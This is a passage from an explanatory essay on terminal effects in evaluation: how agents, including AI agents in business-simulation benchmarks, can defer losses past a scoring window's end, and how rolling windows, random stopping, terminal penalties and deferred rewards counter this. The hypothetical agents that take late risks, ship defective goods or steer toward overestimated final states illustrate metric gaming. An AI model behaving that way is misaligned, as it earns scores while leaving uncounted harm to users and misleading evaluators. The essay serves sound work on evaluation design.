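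In the thirty-day example, an agent trained only on the same day's reward would take the risk every day, since 1.5 is more than 1. If an overseer knows about the delayed loss and subtracts the expected loss of 1, the risky action is worth 0.5. The agent then plays safe every day, including the last ten, so the end date no longer affects its choices. But if the overseer believes that the chance of a loss is 4% instead of 10%, the risky action is valued at 1.1 and the agent takes it every day. Farquhar and colleagues prove that one-step training finds the best policy for the whole task if the approval is perfect. If the approval is imperfect, the agent can still make bad choices, but because of the overseer's mistakes rather than the window's end date.

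Watching for longer can correct those mistakes. An insurer could follow flood policies for several years to learn how often they lead to claims, and use that rate to judge new sales on the day they happen. The salesman's approval would then depend on a forecast his manager understands rather than on whether his own customers happened to have a flood.

How far this can go is unclear. If the overseer turns each observed outcome into the next approval, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning with a delay, and an agent can again gain by making outcomes look good. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of intermediate methods, from an overseer's forecasts to full simulations. They leave it to later work to find which method best combines safety and performance.

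The better choice also depends on the kind of harm. A single sale of underpriced flood cover causes the harm, so scoring for longer would discourage it without requiring the salesman to plan anything complicated. The loan model's trick needed two coordinated steps, and it learned to coordinate them because it was rewarded for the final outcome. Where both dangers exist, a long follow-up is safest as an audit that does not feed into training. Using the audit to choose a policy still favours policies that score well on it, but choosing one of three finished policies puts far less pressure on the measure than training on it for thousands of episodes.

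## Do rolling windows or unannounced end dates remove the problem?

A longer window still has a last day, and the planner in the thirty-day example takes its risks in the ten days before that day. An evaluator can instead start a new window whenever one closes, overlap the windows, have the policy replan every day, or choose the end date at random. Each design stops some policies from deferring losses, but some designs make other policies worse.

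### Successive blocks

Suppose the evaluator scores consecutive 30-day blocks, and losses still pending at the end of a block count in the next one. A planner that optimises only the current block's score cannot change the losses it inherits, so in every block it plays safe for 20 days and then takes the risk for ten. It scores 35 in the first block. In each later block it also loses an average of 10 from the risks it took in the previous block, so it scores 25.

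| Blocks completed | Always safe | Planner for each block alone | Planner for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| 3 | 90 | 85 | 95 |
| 12 | 360 | 310 | 365 |

The planner that optimises each block separately has the same total score as the safe policy after two blocks and falls behind only after three. Over twelve blocks, it takes the risk on 120 days, while a planner that optimises the total score takes it on ten days, all in the last block.

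Rolling evaluation therefore deters late risks only if later scores matter to the planner. As in the earlier calculation with partial weight on later results, the planner still takes the late risk if it gives the next block's score less than half its full weight. The weight can be low because the planner is short-sighted or because it may be gone by then. A salesman who thinks he is more than 50% likely to change jobs before the next block has the same reason to defer as one who faces a single window.

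His departure also distorts the next comparison. If a safe policy takes over after the first block, it earns 30 but loses 10 to risks taken under the previous policy, so it scores 20. An evaluator who compares that with the previous policy's 35 will conclude that the safe policy is much worse.

Someone choosing between finished policies can avoid this by running each one for two blocks and ignoring the first. In the second block, the policy that defers scores 25 and the safe one scores 30, which is the right order. But a planner that knows the first block doesn't count will play safe at the end of that block, defer at the end of the second, and score 35 again.

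### Overlapping windows

Overlapping windows are a useful check on a policy that has adapted to fixed blocks. When a 30-day window slides along the record of the planner for each block alone, the score falls by one a day, from 35 for the window starting on day 1 to 25 for the window starting on day 11. The size of the drop shows how much the planner was deferring, and the ten steps it takes show the lag.

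Using the overlapping windows as the official score can make results worse. Suppose a window closes every evening, and each day the planner maximises the score of the window closing that day. Any loss it causes today will arrive after that window closes, so it takes the risk every day and averages 15 per window. The same short-sighted planner averaged 25 under monthly blocks.

A planner that maximises the sum of all the windows behaves better until the series nears its end. The last day belongs to one window, the day before it to two, and so on. A risk taken on a day that belongs to 15 windows adds 0.5 to each, or 7.5 in all. The expected loss of 1 falls ten days later, on a day that belongs to only five windows, so it subtracts 5. The risk raises the total on any day that belongs to fewer than 20 windows, so this planner takes it on the last 19 days instead of the last ten. Weighting every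 day equally would bring this back to ten, but the scoring would then be equivalent to using one long window.

### Planning afresh at every step

A receding-horizon planner never reaches the end of its plan. In the thirty-day example, it avoids the risk indefinitely if it looks ahead at least eleven days, which is the decision horizon, and takes the risk every day if it looks ahead fewer.

The unstable machine from the control theory discussion shows the same thing. Its controller makes no correction in the last step of a plan. If it plans only one step ahead, every step is a last step, so it never makes a correction and the deviation x grows for ever. *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems* (2023) notes that a one-step horizon without a terminal cost never stabilises an unstable linear system.

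Looking two steps ahead is enough to stabilise this machine. The controller corrects by 0.6x each time, so the deviation shrinks by 40% per step and the total cost is 2.125x². That is 9% above the minimum of 1.952x². Looking three steps ahead reduces the excess to about 0.2%.

Two steps are enough here because the penalty on corrections is small. If that penalty is ten times as large, giving a total penalty of x² + 10u² per step, the two-step controller corrects too little and the deviation still grows by 9% per step. Three steps are then just enough to make the deviation shrink. With a penalty of x² + 100u², the controller needs nine steps.

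Grüne (2007), in *Analysis and design of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes*, gives a general test for controllers with no terminal cost or terminal constraint. Let V_N(x) be the lowest cost over N steps from state x, let x′ be the state after the controller's first step, and let ℓ be the cost of that step. The controller passes if, for some α above 0 and no greater than 1,

V_N(x) ≥ V_N(x′) + α × ℓ in every state.

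The total cost of running the controller indefinitely is then at most 1/α times the lowest possible cost. For the machine with two-step plans, V_2 falls from 1.72x² to 0.62x² in a step that costs 1.36x², so α is 0.81. With one-step plans, V_1 rises from x² to 1.44x², so no positive α works.

A long enough horizon passes the test if the controller can always reduce the cost quickly, relative to the cost of the present state. In the simplest version of Grüne's condition, every state must have a sequence of controls that keeps the cost n steps later below C × σⁿ times the lowest possible cost now, where σ is less than 1. The controller must also be able to hold the system at the target state at no cost. Grüne computes α from C, σ and N by solving a small optimisation problem whose size doesn't depend on how complicated the system is. When correcting the system incurs a high cost, C is large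 and the horizon must be longer.

For models fitted to data, *Data-driven Model Predictive Control* (2025) shows that this kind of bound carries over between the real system and an approximate model, but only up to a maximum horizon length. A longer horizon also takes more computing, which *Adaptive Horizon Model Predictive Control and Al'brekht's Method* (2019) gives as the practical reason to keep a terminal cost even where theory doesn't require one.

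*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the state has hard limits, the standard guarantee that a controller will never run out of acceptable plans assumes that it can stay within those limits from every permitted state, which is very hard to ensure. Some later results drop the assumption but typically require very long horizons. The paper's method adds extra steps to the end of the plan and multiplies their costs by at least 1/α. These heavier costs take the place of a terminal cost, and a larger multiplier guarantees stability from more starting states.

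An evaluator can't copy this by giving extra weight to the last days of a scoring window. The controller plans for the end of its horizon but replans before reaching it, whereas a policy in a scoring window does act during the last days, and the losses it causes then still arrive after scoring ends.

Grüne's condition also does not cover deferred losses like those in the thirty-day example. It requires later costs to be bounded by a multiple of today's cost, but a pending loss adds nothing to today's cost, so no multiple is large enough. An eleven-day lookahead works in that example only because the lag is known to be ten days.

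*Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) illustrates how a short rolling plan can reduce a business's earnings. It simulates an assembly plant with ten periods of steady demand and a supplier that can't deliver chips for part of that time. All the planners learn of the interruption two periods before it starts. The planner that looks ahead over all ten periods delivers all 40 monitors on time and earns 1,766. A plain rolling planner delivers 28 and earns 1,131, while a rolling planner that keeps a buffer delivers 40 and earns 1,732. When Wodecki and colleagues made storage much cheaper, the plain rolling planner also delivered all 40. The buffered and full-horizon planners value final stock differently as well as planning over different horizons, so the gap between their earnings can't be attributed to the horizon alone.

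### A constant chance of stopping

Suppose the run stops after each day with the same probability h, whatever has happened so far. A loss caused today counts only if the run survives the next ten chances to stop, which has a probability of (1 − h)^10. The risky action is then worth 1.5 − (1 − h)^10 and the safe one 1, so the safe action wins whenever

(1 − h)^10 > 0.5.

This holds if h is below about 6.7%, or an average length of more than about 15 days. With an average of 30 days, the loss has a 71% chance of counting and the risky action is worth 0.79, so the planner chooses the safe action every day. Knowing the date doesn't help it, because the expected time remaining is always the same.

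The size of the loss also matters when the end is random, unlike when it is known. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 10, an average window of about two and a half days is enough to deter the policy from risking it.

Long-delayed losses can still fall after the run ends. Consider the action that earns 1.4 and causes the same loss 100 days later. In runs that average 30 days, the loss has only a 3% chance of counting, so the planner takes this action every day. The average run would have to last about 110 days for the planner to avoid it.

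### The last possible day

No evaluator can promise to run forever, and a random end date within a known limit still has a last possible day. Suppose the run is equally likely to end on any day from 21 to 40. If it reaches day 40, nothing later counts. On day 22, the chance that a loss caused that day will count is already below half (9 in 19), so the planner takes the risk from then until the run stops. That averages 9.5 days of risk-taking, only slightly fewer than the ten under a fixed end date, and the expected losses that escape the score fall only from 10 to 7.25.

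A constant daily chance of stopping, combined with a distant limit, works much better. If the chance is 1 in 30 and the run can't go beyond day 90, the planner avoids the risk through day 80 and takes it from day 81 on. Only 7% of runs last that long, so the planner takes the risk on an average of 0.6 days per run.

Keeping a fixed end secret is weaker than either, because a policy can learn the end from experience, for example by training on thousands of 30-day runs. People seem to do something similar. In *The Shadow of the Past*, Leopold-Wildburger describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma between teams that knew neither the length of the game nor the chance of its continuing. The teams apparently treated the new game as finite based on the length of earlier ones.

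### Stopping must not depend on behaviour

Evaluators often stop a run because something has gone wrong. If the thirty-day test stops at the first loss, a policy that takes the risk every day will have ten more gambles still pending, with an expected loss of 10 that nobody counts. Letting the agent declare itself finished is worse, because an agent scored on its daily average can take the risk for ten days and then declare itself finished with a perfect 1.5 a day.

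Stopping rules also reveal information about the goal. The documentation of imitation, a software library for training agents from examples and human feedback, warns against runs whose length depends on success or failure. In CartPole, a standard exercise, the agent balances a pole and the run ends when the pole falls, so an agent can do well after learning only that more steps are better. The documentation therefore recommends runs of fixed length, but a fixed length makes the end known in advance again. Drawing the length at random before the run starts and hiding it from the agent avoids both problems.

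### The price in noise

Random window lengths make scores much noisier. A safe policy that always earns exactly 30 in a fixed window has a standard deviation of 29.5 when the length is random with an average of 30 days. Suppose an evaluator compares it with a policy that earns 1.1 a day, so the average difference is 3. If each policy gets its own random length, it would take about 850 pairs of runs for that difference to reach twice its standard error. If both policies in a pair get the same random length, it would take about four pairs. Sharing the length therefore removes most of the noise from the comparison, as long as neither policy can find out what the length is.

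A learner has a harder time because it must work out from noisy results which actions are rewarded. An experiment with people suggests that this difficulty matters, and its result was the opposite of that in the best-known study of random endings.

### Known and random ends with people

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The other player can retaliate only in later rounds, so cheating resembles deferring a loss. Some students knew that a game would last exactly four rounds. Others saw someone roll a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. The chance of another round was 75%, which also gives four rounds on average.

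In the fourth round, 35% of players with the random end cooperated, compared with 11% of those who knew it was the last round. The 11% is about the same as in single-round games. The known end also reduced cooperation in the first round, from 46% to 35%, which suggests that players anticipated the end. With practice, players cheated more in games of known length but not in games with a random end.

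*The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (Normann and Wallace, 2004) found weaker evidence of an effect. The experimenters told some pairs that they would play exactly 22 rounds and others that they would play at least 22, with the number of extra rounds either unstated or random. Cooperation averaged 42% with the known end, 51% with the unstated end and 60–61% with random ends. These differences were not significant, but each group had only ten pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Cooperation did drop significantly in the last three rounds under the known end, with no comparable drop under the others. The published version, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma*, suggests that people may need to play the whole game several times, as Dal Bó's students did, before backward induction has much effect. *Cooperation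 in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* reports that people gave significantly more to a common fund when they faced a known chance of meeting the same group again than when they knew which round would be the last.

*Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) reports the contrary result. Players could change their choice about six times a second. In games that averaged 20 seconds, people cooperated 63% of the time with a known end and 52% with a random one. In games that averaged 60 seconds, the rates were about equal. Cooperation did collapse in the last few seconds before a known end, but experienced players delayed the collapse rather than bringing it forward. Cheating early gains little in such a game because the other player responds within a fraction of a second.

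Bigoni and colleagues attribute the lower cooperation when games were short on average and ended at random to slow learning. Some games ended almost immediately and others lasted much longer, so players could not easily tell which strategy worked best. In a further treatment, players faced the same varied lengths but were told each length in advance. The comparison suggested that not knowing the length slowed learning more than the variation did.

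Together, these experiments suggest that a random end can prevent the drop in the final rounds. Its effect on behaviour over the whole game is less clear and depends on how fast the other side can respond and how much practice people get.

### Known and random ends with language models

The evidence from AI agents is more limited. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated Dal Bó's design with six language models and compared the percentage of cooperative choices.

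| What the players were told | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10% | 16% |
| No chance of another round | 9% | 33% |
| Exactly four rounds | 21% | 24% |
| 75% chance of another round each time | 38% | 38% |

In the last two rows, the models seem to respond to a random end much as people do, but most of this apparent effect may come from the wording of the instructions. The first two rows describe the same game, yet the models cooperated twice as often when the instructions mentioned a chance of continuing, even though that chance was zero. Claude 3.5's cooperation rate rose from 38% to 100%. GPT-4o cooperated less with the 75% chance than with four fixed rounds, and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always cheated whatever they were told.

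Other studies vary whether the end is announced or test only a known or a hidden end. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o got lower penalties when they knew the number of rounds, while Mistral Large responded less. Penalties should have risen if knowing the end had made cooperation unravel. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games with a known end. Some cooperated most of the time even in the last round and others cheated throughout, so a random end would have had little terminal effect to remove in either group. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the models saw the current round number but weren't told that the game would stop after round 15, and they cooperated 89–95% of the time right up to the end. A hidden end should produce this result, but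 the study had no comparison group that knew the end.

For a random end to work as intended, the model must also reason correctly about it. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) records the reasoning of Google's Gemini in a game with a 75% chance of ending after each round. Gemini calculated an expected length of four rounds and decided to cooperate. The correct average is 1.3 rounds; four would be right if 75% were the chance of continuing. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points a round, cheating a cooperator earns 5, and mutual cheating earns each player 1. Against a player who never forgives, cooperating scores 12 points over four rounds and cheating scores 8. Over 1.3 rounds, cooperating scores 4 and cheating about 5.3, so Gemini's mistake made cooperation look better when cheating would have scored more.

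## Can a terminal penalty stand in for the future?

An evaluator who can't wait for late consequences can estimate them when the window closes and adjust the score by that amount. A correct adjustment removes the terminal effect completely, without a longer window or a hidden end date. But the adjustment is hard to get right for every state in which a policy might finish.

### The exact case

Let V*(s) be the continuation value of state s, meaning the highest expected total that any policy could still collect from s if scoring never stopped. Assume this total is finite. Backward induction normally starts from V_{T+1}(s) = 0. If the evaluator sets V_{T+1}(s) = V*(s) instead, the value on the last day becomes

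V_T(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + E[V*(s′)] } = V*(s).

The second equality is the equation that V* satisfies in the endless problem. The same step gives V_{T−1} = V*, and so on back to the first day. The planner therefore makes the same choices as one with no end date, however short the window is.

For the unstable machine, a terminal penalty of 1.952x² gives the ideal gain of 0.794 even with a one-step horizon. The table shows what happens when this weight is wrong.

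| Terminal weight | Gain | The deviation is multiplied by | Long-run cost above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.200 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 0.277 | 0.923 | 273% |
| 0.976 (half the right value) | 0.593 | 0.607 | 10% |
| 1.952 | 0.794 | 0.406 | 0% |
| 3.904 (twice the right value) | 0.955 | 0.245 | 4% |
| Extremely large | 1.200 | 0 | 25% |

A weight that is too high makes the controller overcorrect, which increases the loss by at most 25%. With a weight of 0.2 or less, the deviation never shrinks.

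In the thirty-day example, the final state only needs to record how many risky actions could still cause a loss. Each has an expected loss of 1. If the evaluator subtracts a penalty of 1 for each, a late risky action is worth 0.5 and the planner chooses safe actions to the end. Any penalty above 0.5 has the same effect on the planner, but a penalty below 1 still distorts comparisons between finished policies. With a penalty of 0.6, the policy that takes risks on the last ten days scores 29 instead of its true 25, which beats a cautious policy that earns 0.95 a day, or 28.5 in total.

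The evaluator's estimate of the chance of a loss can be rough. Any estimate above 5% produces a penalty above 0.5, which is enough to stop the planner from taking the risk on the last ten days. At 4% the penalty is 0.4, and the planner takes the risk again.

### Terminal costs and terminal sets

Control engineers rarely know the exact continuation value of a system with limits, so they use conditions that are easier to satisfy. David Mayne and colleagues collected these conditions in a 2000 survey.

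Suppose the machine's control u must lie between −1 and 1, and the controller has to bring the deviation x to zero. The designer begins with a fallback controller that works for small deviations, such as u = −0.794x. It respects the limits while x is between −1.26 and 1.26, and it shrinks the deviation at every step, so x never leaves that range. This range is the *terminal set*, and every plan must end inside it. The designer also needs a terminal cost φ that falls, under the fallback controller, by at least the stage cost at each step:

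φ(next state) ≤ φ(x) − ℓ(x, u) for every x in the terminal set.

With φ = 1.952x², the two sides are equal.

The terminal set guarantees recursive feasibility, which means that if the controller has an acceptable plan now, it will have one at every later step. Suppose the controller has an N-step plan that respects the limits and ends in the set, and it carries out the first step. The remaining N − 1 steps, followed by one step of the fallback controller, form a new plan that also respects the limits and ends in the set. The same argument applies at each later step.

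The terminal cost φ guarantees stability. The new plan drops the stage cost of the step just taken and adds a fallback step, whose stage cost is no larger than the fall in φ. The planned cost therefore falls by at least the stage cost of the step just taken, and re-optimising may reduce it further. Since the planned cost can't fall below zero, the stage costs must shrink towards zero, and the deviation shrinks with them.

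The terminal set restricts where the controller can start. With three-step plans, the machine can reach the set only from deviations up to about 2.8. From a deviation of 4, it needs eight steps.

The inequality also implies that φ is at least the total cost the fallback controller would incur from that state onwards, so the terminal cost can overestimate the lowest achievable future cost. For the machine, any weight of 1.952 or more satisfies the condition. An evaluator can similarly set the penalty at what a known caretaker would need to correct the final state, instead of estimating the best possible future. For the salesman's flood policies, the penalty could be the price another insurer would charge to take them over.

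### Salvage values

Energy modellers use a simpler terminal value. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues describe how common modelling programs such as TIMES and OSeMOSYS subtract a *salvage value* from the cost of any plant that will outlast the model's final year. For a plant with a lifetime of L years, of which n fall before the end, it is

salvage value = construction cost × (1 − ((1 + d)^n − 1) / ((1 + d)^L − 1)),

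where d is the discount rate. Without discounting, this is the construction cost times the share of the plant's life that remains. The wind farm described earlier costs 30 and lasts 25 years, so if the model builds it ten years before the end, its salvage value is 18. The model charges 12 for it, counts fuel savings of 20 and builds it. Other programs, including PyPSA, spread the cost over yearly payments and count only those due before the end, which has a similar effect.

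The formula leads to the right decision here, but it bases the wind farm's salvage value on its cost, which gives 18, when the remaining fuel savings are worth 30. It would lead to the wrong decision for a plant with the same cost and yearly savings that a new law will close just after the model's final year. That plant would save only 20 before closing and wouldn't be worth building, but the formula would still give it a salvage value of 18, so the model would build it.

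Ruiz Manuel and colleagues say that models with more complicated long-term features, such as long-term storage or equipment that loses efficiency with age, are more likely to need a longer horizon as well.

A terminal value can strongly affect a short plan. In Wodecki and colleagues' simulated factory, the plain and buffered rolling planners plan equally far ahead with the same information, but the plain planner values useful stock at the end of each plan at 1.01 times its replacement cost and the buffered one at 1.20 times. Because of this difference, the buffered planner delivered all 40 monitors in the chip shortage, while the plain one delivered only 28. Storage cost about 0.45% of replacement cost per period and the shortage lasted four periods, so a 1% premium was probably too small to make stocking up worthwhile.

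Valuing stock above its replacement cost could also lead a planner to buy it without limit. Wodecki and colleagues prevent this by applying the higher value only to the quantity the factory should need after the plan ends.

The reservoir example shows why such a limit matters. A three-evening plan should save one of its three shares of water for the fourth evening, when the price is 90 euros. If the designer values every remaining share at 90 euros, the planner saves all three. It earns only 90 euros over the four evenings instead of 200, because the turbine can use only one share an evening. If no evening after the fourth matters, the right terminal value is 90 euros for the first share left over and nothing for the others.

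### How business simulations value the final day

Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, use one of the most complete terminal values in tests of AI agents. An agent starts with $80,000 and runs an international wholesale shop for 30 simulated days. Its final score is

cash + 0.97 × escrow + 0.97 × receivables + 0.85 × inventory − payables − loans.

Escrow is money the sales platform holds until a sale is complete. Receivables are unpaid customer invoices, and payables are the shop's own unpaid bills. Pan, Lian and colleagues chose this rule so that agents couldn't gain from the timing of payments or from unfinished transactions.

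The rule removes the gain from deferring a bill. For the household that postponed its heating bill, the unpaid bill would offset the extra cash in the bank. The late fee would still not count if it fell after the end of the scoring window, so deferring the bill would leave the score unchanged rather than lower it.

Selling off stock before the end still raises the score, though by less than under other rules. An item that cost $100 adds $85 to the final score if the agent still holds it at the end. Selling it for $90 in cash on the last day raises the score by $5, although a shop that stayed open would have to pay about $100 to replace it. In CEO Arena, a product that costs $48 has a salvage value of $15, so an unsold unit loses 69% of its cost instead of 15%, and under rules that count only cash it loses all of it.

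Pan, Lian and colleagues kept this incentive on purpose, to reward agents for turning stock and invoices into cash before the end. Their expert-designed strategies also prioritise recovering cash late in the run. The best of these strategies finished with $436,195, compared with an average of $188,488 for the best AI model.

Valuing stock at 85% of cost is accurate within the simulation, because an agent can sell any stock at that price on any day. In one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash on day 19 but held about $90,000 in stock, and it liquidated the part that was selling slowly. A real shop has no guaranteed buyer at 85% of cost, so the same formula could greatly overvalue goods that nobody wants.

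*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 to run up to four online shops for a year. The final score is the sum of the agent's bank balance, its balance on the sales platform and its money in escrow. Revenue stays in escrow for nine days after shipping, so a score based on the bank balance alone would give the agent no reason to ship anything in the last nine days. Unsold stock adds nothing to the score, although the agent can liquidate it for 10% of its cost.

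| Simulation | Counted at the end | Examples of what is left out |
|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | Cash | Subscribers, product development |
| E-Commerce Bench | Bank and platform balances, escrow in full | Unsold stock, reputation, refunds still to come |
| CEO Arena | Cash, stock at salvage value | Capacity, product knowledge, goodwill |
| Factory-simulator | Cash, customer invoices in full, warehouse stock at salvage value | Unfinished goods, goods in transit, orders due after the end |
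| Business Arena | Cash, 97% of escrow and invoices, 85% of stock, minus bills and loans | Customer and supplier relationships, permits |

Other tests value leftover stock differently. Wodecki and colleagues note that OR-Gym, a collection of planning tasks for learning programs, gives it no value, while the original Vending-Bench counted it at wholesale price, unlike its successor.

Scores based on cash alone can undervalue good decisions as well as encourage bad ones. In one example from Wodecki and colleagues, a factory finishes an order one period late, so it pays a penalty of 8 and receives the customer's payment of 200 after the evaluation ends. Final cash falls by 208, but profit, which includes the unpaid invoice, falls by only 8. A team of AI agents ended a year-long run with a profit of about 204,000, but customers still owed about 212,000, so the cash balance was −15,500 and a cash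 score would have recorded a loss.

### Costs missing from the formula

None of these rules assigns a value to customers or reputation, although both are valuable in the simulations. In E-Commerce Bench, a shop with the lowest reputation gets 15% of the demand it would get with the highest, before limits on market size narrow the gap. If two shops finished with equal balances, they would get the same final score even if one had ruined its reputation in the last week and the other had protected it.

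Faulty goods are a clearer case of an outstanding liability. When the agent ships goods, the simulation decides which ones customers will return, including at least 40% of defective units, but it takes the refunds out of escrow days later. If an agent ships defective goods worth ¥1,000 just before the end, the score includes the full amount in escrow, less commission, and subtracts nothing for the expected refunds of at least ¥400. This gap in the rule is not evidence that any model has exploited it. Business Arena deducts 3% from all escrow, whether or not the goods are defective.

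A terminal penalty that omits one liability can be worse than no penalty. Suppose the planner in the thirty-day example can also use the slower risky action, which earns 1.4 and has an expected loss of 1 after 100 days. With no terminal penalty, it takes the slow risk for 20 days and the original risk for ten. It scores 43, and its true value is 13. If the evaluator subtracts 1 for each pending original risk but omits the slow one, the planner takes the slow risk on all 30 days because that risk isn't penalised. Its score falls to 42 and its true value to 12.

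A penalty can also be too broad. Suppose another action earns 1.5 and has only a 3% chance of causing the loss of 10. Its expected value is 1.2, more than the safe action's. If the evaluator deducts 1 for every pending risk, the planner avoids this action for the last ten days and loses 2 in total expected value. This is also a terminal effect, but it makes the planner too cautious.

Evaluators could measure some of the missing values directly. Pan, Lian and colleagues can save the complete state of a run and continue it with a different model or strategy. Running the same expert strategy from many final states would show how much later profit a good reputation or a satisfied customer brings, and the evaluator could add those amounts to the formula.

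### Estimates that a program learns

Training programs can learn a terminal value instead of taking one from the designer. Many keep an estimate V̂(s) of the rewards that will follow from each state. After each step they compare it with a target, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

target = r + γ × V̂(s′).

Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. If the task really ends, the target is just r because no further reward follows. But when a time limit exists only for convenience in training, Pardo and colleagues recommend keeping the second term.

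Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and could continue indefinitely. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, its discounted future rewards total 100 points. If the program treats the time limit as a real end, it learns that the last step is worth 1 point. With bootstrapping, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, the same as at any other step.

A learned terminal penalty works only if the program can learn what follows a final state from similar states earlier in its training runs. In the 30-day example, losses from risks taken in the first 20 days arrive before the end. If the state includes a list of pending risks, the program can learn that each leads to an average loss of 1 and apply that penalty on day 30. Without that list, it can't distinguish a safe final state from a dangerous one. If losses take 100 days to arrive, no training run includes them, so the learned penalty is zero.

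A policy can also exploit errors in the estimate. Suppose it can finish in any of 100 states, each really worth 50, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The state with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 62.5. A policy that maximises the score will steer towards that state, although the state is no better than the others. The program can correct the error only if some runs continue from that state.

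Asking the agent to estimate the cost of its own unfinished work has a similar weakness. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five language models at each step of a task how much more they would need to spend to finish it. The tasks included puzzles, software repairs and running a warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and task, underestimates were more common than overestimates. When a task succeeded, the models' estimated ranges contained the true figure at most about half the time. These models had nothing to gain from a low estimate, but an agent would benefit from one if its terminal penalty were based on its own forecast.

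### Penalties that the agent can't pay

Limited liability can make even a correctly sized penalty useless. Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider a designer who can change the reward for each outcome but can't see which action the agent chose. In their example of the AI assistant, the designer could raise the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 points to 10,000, but an assistant with 10 points left would still lose only 10. The very detailed answer would still be worth 9 points to the assistant and remain its best choice.

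Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer should instead reward an outcome that the dangerous action can't produce. They prove that some set of rewards will prevent the unwanted outcome if the agent has two actions that share no possible outcomes. In the example, the vague request for more detail always leaves the user neutral, which is normally worth 1 point. If the designer raises this above 9, the assistant chooses the vague request. The user is safe but gets much less help than from the moderate answer. Raising the reward for satisfied users would fail, because the very detailed answer satisfies them slightly more often than the moderate one.

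The paper also claims that without the vague request, the designer couldn't prevent the worst outcome when the assistant's budget is low. Its own formula gives a counterexample in the last round. If a mildly dissatisfied user counts as +1 instead of −20, the moderate answer is worth 9.1 and the assistant chooses it. But few designers would want to reward an assistant for leaving users mildly dissatisfied.

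The cap on losses may be easier to remove for a program than for a person. A company can't pay out more cash than it has, but an evaluator can give it a score below zero. If a simulated company with $50,000 loses a bet of $500,000, the evaluator can subtract the unpaid $450,000 from the score and train on the result. Wodecki and colleagues' simulation allows something like this, and one run by AI agents ended with a cash balance of about −119,000. Negative scores don't help if a model is instructed to maximise a bank balance that stops at zero, or if the final result is only pass or fail.

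### Waiting for the result

Deferred reward avoids having to estimate later losses. In the thirty-day example, the evaluator could stop the policy on day 30, wait until day 40 and then subtract any losses its actions caused. The policy that takes late risks would score 25 on average, and the safe one would score 30. This differs from a forty-day window because the policy can't take new risks while the evaluator waits.

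The delay, like a longer window, has to be at least as long as the lag. Deferred scores are also noisier than a terminal penalty, because sometimes none of the late gambles causes a loss. An evaluator would need about 15 runs before the average difference of 5 reached twice its standard error, whereas a correct terminal penalty of 1 per pending risk gives the right answer in a single run.

A *clawback* pays the reward immediately and takes some of it back if a loss arrives later. To deter a risk, the clawback must be much larger than the gain from taking it. Each late risk in the example earns an extra 0.5 and goes wrong one time in ten. If the evaluator takes back only the extra 0.5 after a loss, the policy still gains an average of 0.45 per risk. The clawback must exceed 5 points per loss to remove that gain.

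In general, if a risk gains g and has a probability p of causing a loss, the clawback must be greater than g/p to deter it. For a risk that goes wrong once in a thousand times, that is more than a thousand times the gain, which few people could repay. Limited liability then keeps the penalty too small, especially if the person has spent the money or left the firm. Holding the pay in a separate account until the risk has passed makes it easier to recover, but doesn't increase the amount available. Foster and Young's result on hedge funds also shows that postponing a bonus can't separate skilled managers from lucky ones if investors see only past returns.

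A developer can defer rewards in training by recording each action and assigning its reward when the result arrives. This slows training, and by then the model may have changed so much that the old action is a poor guide to its present behaviour. Deferral is easier when an evaluator is choosing between finished models, because the evaluator can publish a provisional score and correct it later.

An evaluator can also combine estimating with waiting. An insurer can deduct the expected claims from a salesman's bonus in December, hold back part of the rest and settle the difference when the claims arrive. This gives the salesman a reason to avoid underpriced policies at the time of sale.
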